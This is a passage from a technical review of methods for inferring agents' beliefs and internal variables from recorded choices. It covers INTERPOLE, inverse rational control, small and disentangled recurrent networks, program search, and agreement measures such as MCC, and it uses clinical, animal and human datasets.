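T and O appear in both parts of the likelihood, which is a problem for an observer interested only in the doctor. Values that match what the doctor believes fit the actions better, while values that match how the test really behaves fit the test results better. If the doctor is badly mistaken, the estimate could fall somewhere in between.

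### Tests on simulated doctors

Hüyük and colleagues simulated two doctors, one who knows the test's real error rates and one who has the mistaken belief in the example above. They compared INTERPOLE with four other methods. The table gives the divergence between the true and estimated beliefs, multiplied by 1,000, and the error in predicting when the biased doctor stops testing.

| Method | Belief error, accurate doctor | Belief error, biased doctor | Stopping error, biased doctor |
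|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.6 | 3.8 | 2.14 |
| Disease model and rewards, fitted together | 26.1 | 84.9 | 3.12 |
| Disease model first, then decision boundaries | 42.7 | 83.2 | 3.80 |
| Disease model first, then rewards | 42.7 | 83.2 | 3.46 |
| Recurrent network | No beliefs | No beliefs | 2.22 |

The recurrent network predicted the biased doctor's stopping times about as well as INTERPOLE did, so predictive accuracy alone would not be a reason to prefer the model with beliefs. The methods that first fit a model of the disease made much larger errors in estimating beliefs than in predicting behaviour.

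The biased doctor tends to declare a patient healthy after two negative results. INTERPOLE and the method that fits the disease first both reproduced this, but INTERPOLE correctly put the doctor's confidence threshold at about 90%, while the other method put it at about 70%. They differ because, as in the worked example, two negative results give a 0.9 probability that the patient is healthy under the error rates the doctor assumes, but 0.69 under the real ones. An auditor relying on the lower figure would think the doctor reckless, when the actual fault is too much trust in the test.

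This known-answer test favoured the model because the simulated doctors followed its equations. The researchers also supplied T and η, and for the biased doctor b₁ too, because an error in b₁ could offset an error in O during training. For example, a doctor who is 75% confident after one negative result may have started at 50% and trusted the test a lot, or started at 67% and trusted it less.

### Doctors diagnosing Alzheimer's disease

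The real records came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which followed 1,737 patients with visits every six months. After removing visits with gaps or missing scores, the researchers had 1,626 patients, typically with three visits each. The hidden states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. The action was whether to order an MRI scan. The outcomes were a cognitive score sorted into three categories and, if there was a scan, the size of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

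INTERPOLE predicted the scans about as well as the recurrent network, but neither did very well. Given one visit with a scan and one without, INTERPOLE gives the visit with the scan the higher probability 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the recurrent network, 51% to 54% for the other methods, and 50% for guessing.

The fitted beliefs suggest explanations for individual patients. For one patient with normal functioning, the belief stayed near the decision boundary after the first visit, and the patient had a scan at about half the visits. Another patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the fitted policy gave a scan a high probability. A scan at the third visit made the fitted belief in impairment almost certain, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that the doctor could have known this 12 months earlier. A third patient's scans barely changed the fitted belief, but they were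 still worth ordering because, according to the model, an unfavourable result would have moved the belief sharply towards impairment.

The same reasoning, applied to all patients, labelled 6.5% of them as diagnosed late, and 9.3% of those over 75. It labelled 19% of scans as uninformative, meaning that no result would have changed the belief much. Among patients who already had signs of impairment at their first visit, 26% of scans were labelled uninformative.

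These percentages depend on beliefs that nobody could check, since the records don't contain what the doctors thought. They also come from one policy fitted to all the doctors, so a "late" scan may just reflect a doctor with a different threshold.

Hüyük and colleagues asked nine clinicians from four countries to compare ways of presenting the results. All nine preferred the path of beliefs through the triangle to a list of actions and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to reward functions. The clinicians chose which picture best expressed a given hypothesis, so their answers are evidence that the pictures are readable but don't show whether they are correct.

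One clinician disputed the medical hypothesis itself, saying that MRI is a poor test for early dementia and that guidelines recommend it mainly to rule out other causes, such as ones that need surgery. The doctor in the example had probably ordered the scan because the cognitive score had worsened slightly. A model with three stages of dementia has no state for other causes, so it can only represent such a scan as an attempt to find out the stage. It also assumes that the doctor decides on the scan before seeing that visit's cognitive score, which may be one reason its predictions were weak.

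### Assuming that the agent acts optimally on a mistaken model

INTERPOLE allows any decision boundary, whether or not it serves the doctor's aims. Inverse rational control instead assumes that the agent does the best it can given its own understanding of the world, and infers that understanding. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) introduced the method with a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and each box shows a colour that is a clue to whether it contains food. Opening a box subtracts 0.3 from the animal's reward, moving one step subtracts 0.2, and getting food adds 1.

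The animal knows how the task works but has the wrong numbers. In the first box, food really appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal assumes 0.20 and 0.10. If food appears at rate γ and disappears at rate ε, the chance of finding some t steps after emptying the box, ignoring the colours, is

γ/(γ + ε) × (1 − (1 − γ − ε)ᵗ).

| Steps since the animal emptied the box | Real chance of food | Chance the animal expects |
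|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The animal is too hopeful at first, so it tends to return early. Wu and colleagues search for the rates, costs and colour probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely. For each guess, they calculate the animal's best policy, with some randomness added, and use expectation-maximisation to handle the hidden beliefs. They divide the beliefs into a limited number of levels to keep the calculation manageable. They report that the method recovered the simulated animal's parameters.

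Their observer sees the same colours as the animal. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) removed this assumption in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, because an experimenter cannot record the noise in an animal's senses. In their task, a firefly blinks once and the agent has to steer to where it was, judging its own movement only from how the ground appears to move past. They first trained one network to act well for any set of assumptions θ about the task, so they didn't have to solve the task again for each guess. They then repeatedly sampled 50 sequences of what the agent might have sensed, and adjusted θ to make these and the recorded actions more likely.

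With 500 trips of about 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates came close to the true values. The agent was again simulated and acted optimally given its own beliefs, so the experiment tested the fitting procedure but not the assumption of optimality.

Beliefs inferred from an artificial network's behaviour can also be checked against its internal activity. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) used the same approach to interpret both behaviour and neural activity. According to Pitkow, they trained a network to forage, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then found those beliefs in its activity.

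More recent work extends the approach to human behaviour. *AutoToM* (2025), which addresses everyday reasoning about other minds, automatically proposes and adjusts a model linking an agent's beliefs and goals to its actions, then infers those beliefs and goals by assuming that the agent acts rationally. In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) recommend inverse models for natural tasks such as walking over rough ground. People slow down and take shorter steps on such ground, which may be because they are unsure where the footholds are, expect their own steps to vary, or are especially keen not to fall. Rothkopf and Hayhoe argue that natural behaviour mixes these causes, and suggest laboratory tasks that keep them mixed but let the experimenter control each one.

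### Beliefs and preferences that explain the same choice

The foraging animal shows how different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. Suppose it ignores the colours and opens the box as soon as the expected food is worth more than the penalty for opening. With its mistaken rates and a penalty of 0.3, it opens after two steps, when the expected food is worth 0.34. An animal that knows the real rates but minds opening less, with a penalty of 0.25, also opens after two steps, when the expected food is worth 0.27.

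*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the general problem for agents that see the full state. The unknowns are the rewards, the agent's beliefs about transitions, and the discount factor. By the paper's count, a task with four states and two actions has 37 unknown numbers, and the policy provides only four numbers from which to infer them.

They also give a reward function that explains any policy in which every action has some chance. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, r(s,a) = ln π(a|s). In their model, choices follow a softmax over action values, and the value of a state is

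V(s) = ln Σₐ exp( r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)] ),

where β is the discount factor and the expectation uses the agent's beliefs. Setting V to zero everywhere solves this equation, because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1. The beliefs then multiply zero and have no effect, so every possible set of beliefs fits the behaviour equally well. Assuming optimality therefore reveals nothing about beliefs until the observer also restricts the rewards.

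Economists often restrict the beliefs instead, by assuming that they match the real probabilities. They can then estimate the rewards, but this assumption rules out the mistaken beliefs that someone studying beliefs wants to find. When the reward is obvious, researchers can fix the reward and estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, they could then infer how servers believe the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning.

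Changing the environment can also help distinguish the two animals. If the experimenter halves the amount of food, the mistaken animal needs a chance above 0.6 to make opening worthwhile, so it waits seven steps, while the well-informed animal needs a chance above 0.5 and waits five.

### What each assumption costs

Assuming that an agent is optimal ties its thresholds to its rewards and its model of the world, which leaves far fewer possible explanations of its behaviour. If the assumption is false, the method can attribute to the agent beliefs it doesn't have. *Frugal inference for control* (Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2025) studies agents that know exactly how their world works but incur a penalty for each bit of information they extract from past observations. If the penalty is large enough, exact Bayesian updating is no longer the best strategy. It is replaced by a family of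 strategies that extract less information, all equally good and related by rotations or reflections.

An agent balancing a pole on a cart can save effort in two ways. It can give new observations too much weight and keep reversing the cart to correct the resulting errors, or give them too little weight and correct smoothly. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues show that each strategy looks like exact inference under a different mistaken model of the world. An observer using inverse rational control could therefore conclude that the two agents misunderstand the world in opposite ways, when both understand it perfectly and are saving effort.

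INTERPOLE can fit agents with poor thresholds, and Hüyük and colleagues claim only to describe how an agent is effectively behaving. But the method still assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule with fixed T and O, and a doctor who dismisses results that contradict a first impression does not. Because the thresholds can vary, different beliefs can also produce the same actions. The table compares the doctor from the worked example with one who knows the real error rates, has a threshold of 66%, and responds more sharply to changes in belief.

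| Results so far | Mistaken doctor's belief in health | Declares healthy | Accurate doctor's belief in health | Declares healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| One negative | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Two negatives | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Both doctors have η = 20 and differ only in O and in their mean vectors, with the accurate doctor's points at 0.41 and 0.91. They behave identically until the second negative result, so short patient records, like most in the Alzheimer's study, provide little evidence about which beliefs led to a choice. Longer records help because each additional result provides another test of the update rule.

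Even unlimited records would not determine the names of the hidden states. Swapping two states throughout T, O, b₁ and the mean vectors leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so three states can be named in six ways. INTERPOLE starts from random values, so someone has to name the states from the fitted outcomes, for instance by calling a state "dementia" if severe cognitive scores are most common in it. The number of states comes from the medical literature. Hüyük and colleagues defend this choice because they want to model the categories doctors think in, whether or not they match the disease itself. But another of the nine clinicians objected that cognitive decline is a continuum, and that the triangle wrongly suggests a direct route from normal functioning to dementia.

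In inverse rational control, a number means "the probability of food in the first box" because the experimenter built the box and wrote that variable into the model. The animal might represent something else, such as the number of steps since it last opened the box. Without the colours, behaviour could not distinguish the two, because the expected chance of food rises with every step and a step count would only relabel the belief. The experimenter can use the colours to test this by showing one that strongly suggests food just after the animal has emptied the box. An animal that tracks the probability of food should then return early, while one that only counts steps should not.

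## Fitting small recurrent networks to choices

INTERPOLE and inverse rational control require an observer to decide in advance what the agent keeps track of. A recurrent network can instead learn from the recorded choices what information to carry from one trial to the next. Large networks spread this information over dozens of units, which makes it hard to interpret. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) therefore uses networks with just one to four units, so that a person can plot how each unit changes.

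### One network for each subject

The simplest task is reversal learning. On each trial, a monkey picks one of two options, one rewarded with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. At some point the probabilities swap without warning. In the two-stage task, each option usually leads to one place but sometimes to another, and the places have different chances of reward. A harder version also reverses which option usually leads where.

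After each trial, the network receives the action, the place it led to and the reward, then updates its units and outputs a probability for each option on the next trial. Training adjusts the network's weights to make one subject's recorded choices as probable as possible. Each unit may then correspond to one of that subject's internal variables, such as the value of an option.

Ji-An and colleagues compared these networks with more than 30 classical models from three families. Model-free learners adjust the value of each action directly from rewards. Model-based learners also use knowledge of where each action leads, and Bayesian learners update a belief about which option is currently better.

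A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while a classical model typically has 2 to 10 parameters, so the network might win just by memorising the record. To prevent this, the researchers used nested cross-validation:

1. Cut a subject's record into blocks of about 150 trials and divide them among ten folds.
2. Set one fold aside for testing.
3. Fit networks to eight of the other nine folds, and use the ninth to choose settings such as when to stop training. Repeat this with each of the nine in turn.
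4. Test the best of these networks on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with each fold as the test fold, and average the results.

A network was the most accurate model in every animal dataset. Networks also beat every classical model that had as many internal variables as the network had units, although some of the gains were small. The networks predicted the animals' choices better than an ideal Bayesian learner built with full knowledge of how the task works, which suggests that the animals did not use the best possible strategy.

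### Counting the variables

The dimensionality of behaviour is the smallest number of functions of the past that an observer needs to predict future behaviour as well as possible. Ji-An and colleagues estimate it as the number of network units beyond which adding more does not significantly improve predictions.

| Task | Subjects | Trials | Units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 15,500 in total | 1 or 2 for most animals |
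| Reversal learning | 10 mice | 67,009 in total | 1 or 2 for most animals |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 33,957 in total | 1 or 2 for most animals |
| Two-stage | 10 mice | 133,974 in total | 1 or 2 for most animals |
| Two-stage with reversing transitions | 17 mice | 230,237 in total | 1 to 4 |
| Three-option reversal learning | 1,010 people | 160 each | 5 to 20 |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 150 each | 5 to 20 |
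| Two-stage, with a choice at each stage | 1,961 people | About 200 each | 5 to 20 |

The human tasks have more actions or more kinds of reward, so the higher numbers alone don't show that people keep track of more than animals do.

This count is easier to defend than an interpretation of any single unit, because a smooth relabelling of two variables still leaves two variables. However, it is too low if the record is too short to reveal a variable or if the variable changes very slowly, and too high if the network needs extra units to reproduce a strongly nonlinear rule. In tests on simulated learners, the best network had as many units as the learner had variables.

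The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject before they beat the classical models. Few experiments on people are that long, so Ji-An and colleagues used distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one. They first trained a 20-unit teacher network on all the subjects' choices, with a label identifying each subject. They then trained a small student network for each subject to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the subject's actual choices. A probability of 0.8 is more informative than a single choice, which might have been the less likely one.

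For one representative mouse, a student network beat the best classical model with 350 trials, while a network trained only on that mouse's choices needed 3,000 trials to do so. However, the student also reflects patterns from other mice, so an observer studying what is peculiar to this mouse should check any unusual feature against the mouse's own choices.

### Reading a one-unit network

With two options, A and B, the agent's current preference is the log-odds

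L = ln( P(A) / P(B) ).

L is positive when the agent prefers A and zero when the agent is indifferent. To interpret a one-unit network, the observer plots the change in L from one trial to the next, ΔL, against L, with a separate curve for each combination of action and reward.

A simple value learner shows what to look for. It stores one number Q, the value of A, and treats −Q as the value of B. After choosing A, it moves Q a fraction α of the way towards the reward r, which is 1 or 0. After choosing B, it moves Q the same fraction of the way towards −r. If its log-odds are L = 2ηQ, where η sets how consistently it follows its values, then

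ΔL = α(L* − L),

where L* is 2η after a reward for A, −2η after a reward for B, and 0 after no reward. Each curve is a straight line with slope −α that crosses zero at L*. The slope therefore gives the learning rate, and the crossing point is the preference the agent would settle on if the same thing kept happening.

The table gives ΔL in the monkeys' task for a value learner with α = 0.3 and η = 1.5 and for a Bayesian learner. The Bayesian learner has a belief p that A is the better option, expects the options to swap with probability 0.05 on each trial, and has log-odds of 4(2p − 1).

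| What happened | Value learner, L = −3 | L = 0 | L = 3 | Bayesian learner, L = −3 | L = 0 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward | +1.8 | +0.9 | 0 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| A, no reward | +0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| B, reward | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| B, no reward | +0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

At L = −3, both learners choose A only about 5% of the time. If A then brings a reward, the value learner's L rises to −1.2 and its chance of choosing A rises to 23%. Its L changes more when the reward is more surprising. The Bayesian learner's L changes less at −3 than at 0, because a strong belief is harder to shift.

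After an unrewarded choice of either option, the value learner drifts towards indifference. The Bayesian learner instead updates the same way after a failure of A as after a success of B, so only two of its four curves are distinct.

For one-unit networks, plotting the log-odds instead of the unit's raw activity avoids the relabelling problem. Two networks may store the same preference on different scales, but if they always predict the same probabilities, their plots are identical.

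### What the plots revealed

The one-unit network Ji-An and colleagues fitted to one monkey's choices looked much more like the value learner. Unrewarded trials moved it towards indifference, and unexpected rewards produced large changes. But it also had features that none of the classical models had. Its curves were bent, so the learning rate depended on the strength of its current preference. The two curves for unrewarded choices separated at strong preferences, and repeated rewards for one option led to a stronger final preference than repeated rewards for the other.

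Suppose a rat in the two-stage task chooses A, ends up where B usually leads, and gets a reward there. A model-free learner would be more likely to choose A again, while a model-based learner would switch towards B. The fitted networks instead moved towards indifference between A and B. Several rats and mice showed this pattern, and those with a stronger pattern tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.62).

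For networks with two units, the researchers plotted arrows showing how both units change after each outcome. In the monkey's network, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.4, repeated failures of the better option would lower its value to 0.4 but no further, so the monkey would become indifferent but would not come to prefer the other option. With a drift towards zero, the preference would eventually reverse. Adding the drift towards the other option's value to a classical model made it almost as accurate as the two-unit network, which is good evidence that this drift reflects a real pattern in the monkey's choices.

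The same plots work for artificial agents. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many rounds of a task until it can adapt within a round by changing its internal activity rather than its weights. Ji-An and colleagues trained such an agent, a recurrent network with 48 units, on the two-stage task. It earned 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for random choices and 0.68 for an agent told the correct action.

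Earlier work had interpreted agents of this kind as model-based learners, based on their prediction errors and how often they repeat a choice after each outcome. The agent's log-odds plot instead resembled that of a Bayesian learner with a single belief, though not exactly. For a given outcome, the Bayesian learner's ΔL depends only on L, but the agent's points formed several parallel curves because traces of earlier trials distorted its inference. Before training converged, the agent's plot did not resemble that of any known model.

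### Penalising every piece of stored information

The log-odds do not describe the whole state of a network with two units, so relabelling becomes a problem again. Suppose an agent stores separate values Q₁ and Q₂ for two actions and chooses according to their difference. A network could store 2Q₁ and Q₁ + Q₂ instead. Their difference is also Q₁ − Q₂, and both original values can be calculated from them, so a network with suitable update rules would make exactly the same predictions. But the agent changes only Q₁ when it takes the first action, while the network would change both of its units, so an observer who inferred the agent's update rules from the network's would get them wrong.

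The disentangled recurrent network, or DisRNN, penalises such mixtures. *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with five latent variables, each updated by its own small network. Each latent variable passes through a noisy bottleneck between trials, and each input to an update network, whether an observation or another latent variable, passes through a further bottleneck.

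A bottleneck replaces its input z with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean mz and variance v, where training sets m and v. The penalty is the KL divergence of this distribution from a standard normal distribution:

½( m²z² + v − 1 − ln v ).

If m = 0 and v = 1, the penalty is zero and the output is pure noise, so the bottleneck is closed. If m = 1 and v = 0.01, almost all the information gets through, and the penalty for z = 1 is 2.3. Training minimises the prediction error plus β times the sum of the penalties. With β = 0.01, this second bottleneck adds 0.023 per trial to the training loss. Training will therefore tend to close it unless the information improves the log-probability of the choices by more than 0.023 per trial.

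Storing 2Q₁ and Q₁ + Q₂ would require more open bottlenecks than storing Q₁ and Q₂ separately, because the update of one variable would depend on the other. Training therefore favours storing the two values separately.

Miller and colleagues tested the network on two simulated agents whose workings they knew, using 1,000 sessions of 500 trials for each. For the agent that kept a separate value for each action, the network opened bottlenecks for only two of its five latent variables. These two variables closely tracked the two action values, and each changed only after the corresponding action was taken.

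The other learner was an actor-critic agent with two variables. The first is an average of recent rewards, whichever action produced them. The second is a preference between the actions, which changes according to whether a reward is above or below that average. The network recovered both variables and the dependence of the second on the first. It also recovered the single variable of a third agent, which counts pulses of evidence for left and right.

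Miller and colleagues fitted three networks at each of nine values of β. When β was too high, the networks were too simple and predicted poorly. When it was too low, they predicted well but had more open bottlenecks than the agent had variables and dependencies. For all three agents, the simplest networks that predicted well had the correct structure.

The researchers then studied data from 20 rats choosing between two options whose chances of reward drifted over time. Human experts had already developed a model of this dataset with three components: fast learning from rewards, a slower tendency to repeat choices, and a very slow component resembling the gambler's fallacy. With β = 0.003, the DisRNN predicted the rats' choices about as well as this model, and with β = 0.001 slightly better.

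For one example rat, the network used one latent variable with β = 0.03, two with β = 0.01 and three with β = 0.003. The single variable mixed learning from rewards with repetition. The second was a slower variable for repetition alone. The third changed more slowly still and altered how the other two were updated, whereas the slow component in the experts' model affects choices directly. Reporting only one of these networks would mislead readers about how firmly the data determine the rat's variables.

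Two extensions from 2025 apply the method to new kinds of data. In *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) trained a DisRNN on the choices of mice. They then froze its memory and trained a separate network to predict the animals' dopamine responses from the latent variables and the current choice and reward. The dopamine network relied on the same latent variables as the choice predictions did.

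Its error was 1.66, compared with 2.22 for a baseline that used only whether the mouse had been rewarded, so the latent variables contained relevant information about the past. A classical learning model trained on dopamine alone did almost as well, with an error of 1.67. The overlap in latent variables is weaker evidence than it may seem, because variables that the first stage of training had shut off probably contained little information that the dopamine network could use.

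*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* describes a task with hidden structure on several timescales and trains a DisRNN on it, first with simulated data from a handcrafted model, then with the choices of 41 people. The latent variables matched the abstract structure of the task. Pretraining on simulated data reduces the amount of human data needed, but some of the network's structure may have carried over from the handcrafted model.

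### Estimators trained on simulated agents

An observer who already has a plausible model can use it to simulate thousands of agents, whose internal variables are known, and train a network to recover those variables from the agents' choices. The trained network can estimate the same variables for real subjects.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) call their version LaseNet in *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*. It is most useful when the probability of the choices is too hard to calculate. In one task, a player sees three coloured arrows and presses left or right. One colour is correct at any time, and the player has to learn which. If two arrows point left, pressing left does not reveal which colour the player followed, so the number of possible sequences of hidden choices multiplies with every trial.

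On simulated players, LaseNet identified the colour correctly 92.3% of the time. Sequential Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, was correct 71.5% of the time, even though Pan and colleagues gave it the players' true parameters. On real mice, LaseNet's estimates were mostly similar to those of existing methods, but the true values are unknown.

Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, estimate parameters that can change from trial to trial, such as the learning rate. They trained their network, t-RNN, on 2,000 simulated value learners whose parameters occasionally jumped to new values. They applied versions of it to two groups of people. In one group, of 101 people, t-RNN predicted choices better than a model with fixed parameters, but worse than a network trained directly on the choices.

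The tendency to repeat choices varied more among participants with bipolar disorder than among healthy ones. For a typical participant, the estimate of this tendency correlated at 0.64 with a simple running count of repeated choices. This supports the estimate, but also suggests that the count contains much of the same information.

These methods label every variable clearly, but the labels come from the simulated agents used for training. A network trained only on value learners would estimate values for a Bayesian learner too. Pan and colleagues note that LaseNet gives no measure of uncertainty and cannot detect data from a different kind of agent. When they assumed four hidden states for simulated agents that had three, accuracy fell considerably. Ger and colleagues suggest training on several kinds of agent at once, so that the network can also estimate which kind produced the data.

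### Searching for short programs

Another approach is to search for a model written as a computer program. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, a tool that combines a large language model with an evolutionary algorithm. The language model writes candidate programs, the observer scores them by how well they predict the recorded choices, and the best ones become starting points for new candidates. For each of three species performing a reward-learning task, the programs they found predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive models.

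A program that predicts well can still be long or contain parts that the data do not determine. For example, if a program multiplies a value by two adjustable numbers before choosing, only their product affects the choices. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) therefore adds one component that rejects programs with an invalid structure and another that removes redundant parameters. On three tasks, the resulting models were about as accurate as models designed for each task.

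*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a program search that rewards simplicity as well as fit. The resulting programs made new predictions, some of which the researchers confirmed by reanalysing existing data. They argue that neural models lack the identifiability of symbolic ones. But programs can be relabelled too, and preferring short ones merely selects one version, much as the penalty does in a DisRNN.

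A stronger test is whether a formula also works on a different task. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* describes formulas extracted from networks that model how people gather information. In a separate two-option task, the formulas also predicted 89 people's choices better than a standard rule that gives a bonus to less familiar options.

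### Whether equally good networks agree

Ji-An and colleagues found that networks trained on different parts of a subject's record made consistent predictions. The plots of log-odds for one-unit networks should therefore agree as well, but the units in larger networks may still differ.

The clearest evidence that a network can predict choices well without recovering the agent's variables comes from two-unit networks without bottlenecks, which Miller and colleagues fitted to their simulated agents. For the actor-critic agent, larger networks raised the average probability assigned to its choices by only about 0.02 percentage points, so two units predicted them almost as well. Yet the units did not correspond to the agent's two variables, and each unit's update depended on the other unit and on both inputs. For the agent with separate action values, two-unit networks often did find the right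 variables. An observer could not have distinguished these cases by predictive accuracy alone.

Bottlenecks helped with all three simulated agents, but those agents had few variables and simple updates, which the penalty favours. If an animal's variables were mixtures, several DisRNNs might converge on a simpler set that the animal does not use. Miller and colleagues accept that their method produces hypotheses, which may not match the brain's mechanisms.

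A direct test would fit many networks to the same real subject's choices, keep those that predict equally well, and compare their internal variables. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this systematically. The comparison matters more with distillation, because a student learns only the teacher's probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that students trained this way can match a teacher's accuracy with very different features.

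*Excessive Flexibility?* examines how a recurrent network can adapt to individual differences as it receives a subject's choices. In a network trained on many subjects, some units might therefore record what kind of subject produced the choices, such as a fast or slow learner. The subject need not store any such variable, even if it improves the network's predictions.

Brain recordings can help distinguish networks that behave alike. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that people and animals make in a cognitive task, rather than to perform the task perfectly. The networks' internal dynamics correctly predicted qualitative features of neural recordings from macaques. Choices alone could not provide this evidence about the mechanism, although several networks might share the same qualitative features.

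## Testing a recovered representation

A model can predict an agent's choices well and still be wrong about the agent's variables, as happened with the two-unit networks fitted to simulated actor-critic learners. An observer therefore needs other tests, and the table lists six, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on held-out records | The model captures regularities that recur under the same conditions | It may use a stand-in for the agent's feature |
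| Putting the model in control | It also copes with the states its own actions lead to | It may succeed in a different way from the agent |
| Agreement across refits and equally good models | The data and the method together settle the answer | All the models may share a mistake |
| Known-answer test | The method can find representations of this kind | The real agent may be of another kind |
| Predicting what happens when one feature changes | The agent's actions depend on that feature | The agent may compute the feature in another form |
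| Comparison with the agent's internals | The agent stores the feature and acts through it | The feature may do something else in other situations |

In a known-answer test, the experimenter runs the recovery method on an agent whose representation they wrote. This tests the method, so it can't replace a test on the agent being studied.

### Prediction and control

Held-out accuracy is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy of always predicting the most common action. The ceiling is the accuracy of a perfect model, which depends on how random the agent is. If the junction car follows its rule 95% of the time, a perfect model predicts 95% of its actions correctly, so a model that predicts only 90% has missed something. Observers rarely know the ceiling but can estimate it by fitting a large, flexible network to the same records.

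A model that reaches the ceiling on one set of inputs may still fail on others. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two models may agree on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and then differ on unfamiliar ones.

Putting the model in control exposes some of these failures. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, made simplified copies of networks that play Atari games. In Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the copies scored between 377 and 423. The copies failed in rare situations. For example, the player has to press fire to continue after clearing the first board, but the copy did not, and the game timed out. Such moments are a tiny share of all frames, so errors in them would hardly affect average accuracy.

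A good control score is weak evidence that a model has recovered the agent's representation. If the observer can query the agent, a better test is to let the model act, query the agent at each step for the action it would have taken, and count how often the two actions differ.

### Measures of agreement

The observer needs a measure to compare a fitted representation with a known one or with another fitted one. Each measure is insensitive to certain differences.

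The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares features one by one. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes how to compute it: the observer calculates the correlation between every true feature and every fitted feature, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and averages the correlations of those pairs. If the observer uses absolute correlations, MCC does not depend on the order, sign or scale of the features.

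A second measure is the fit after a linear map. The observer finds the matrix W that best predicts the true features z from the fitted features ẑ, both with their averages subtracted, and calculates

R² = 1 − Σ‖z − Wẑ‖² / Σ‖z‖².

R² also ignores any invertible linear mixing of the features, as does the mean canonical correlation.

The Rand index compares two groupings of states. It is the share of pairs of states that both groupings put together or both keep apart. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance, so identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. It ignores the names of the groups and everything about the features except which states they separate.

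Suppose the junction car stores both distances, x and y, and gives way when x is greater than y. The distances are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and variance, and the observer subtracts the mean from each. The last column of the table compares the car's two action groups with the groups from the best readout of the fitted features.

| Fitted features | MCC | R² | Adjusted Rand index |
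|---|---|---|---|
| 2y and −3x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x − y and x + y | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ and y³ | 0.77 | 0.60 | 1 |
| x − y only | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 |
| x only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With x only, the best readout gives way whenever x is above average, which matches the car in 75% of states. The readout and the car agree on whether two states get the same action if the readout is right about both states or wrong about both, which has probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Chance gives 0.5, so the adjusted index is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. MCC is still perfect because it is computed only over paired features, and here there is just one pair.

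The right measure depends on what the data can determine. A softmax readout determines the features only up to a linear map, so a low R² between two such models would be a failure, but a low MCC would not.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proved that MCC can approach 1 for mixed features if the true features are strongly correlated. For example, the fitted features 2x + y and x + 2y have an MCC of 0.89 when x and y are independent. If the correlation between x and y is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the mixing is the same. The paper also found that MCC becomes unreliable with more than about one fitted feature per ten samples, because some features will match by chance. It recommends reporting the score of random features alongside the result.

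### Refits and known answers

The observer tests agreement by comparing equally good refits from different random starts and different parts of the record. If a feature appears in only some of these refits, the data do not determine it. Agreement is more convincing when the models differ in design.

Retraining the agent is a different test. If five separately trained agents all have the same feature, that is evidence about what the training produces, but it doesn't show that the observer has correctly recovered any one agent's representation.

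A known-answer test is most informative when it compares the recovered features with the true ones. The traffic study had two controllers with known features but mainly reported how well the trees copied the controllers' actions. Tests on simulated learners did compare the recovered variables with the true ones, but those learners were simple.

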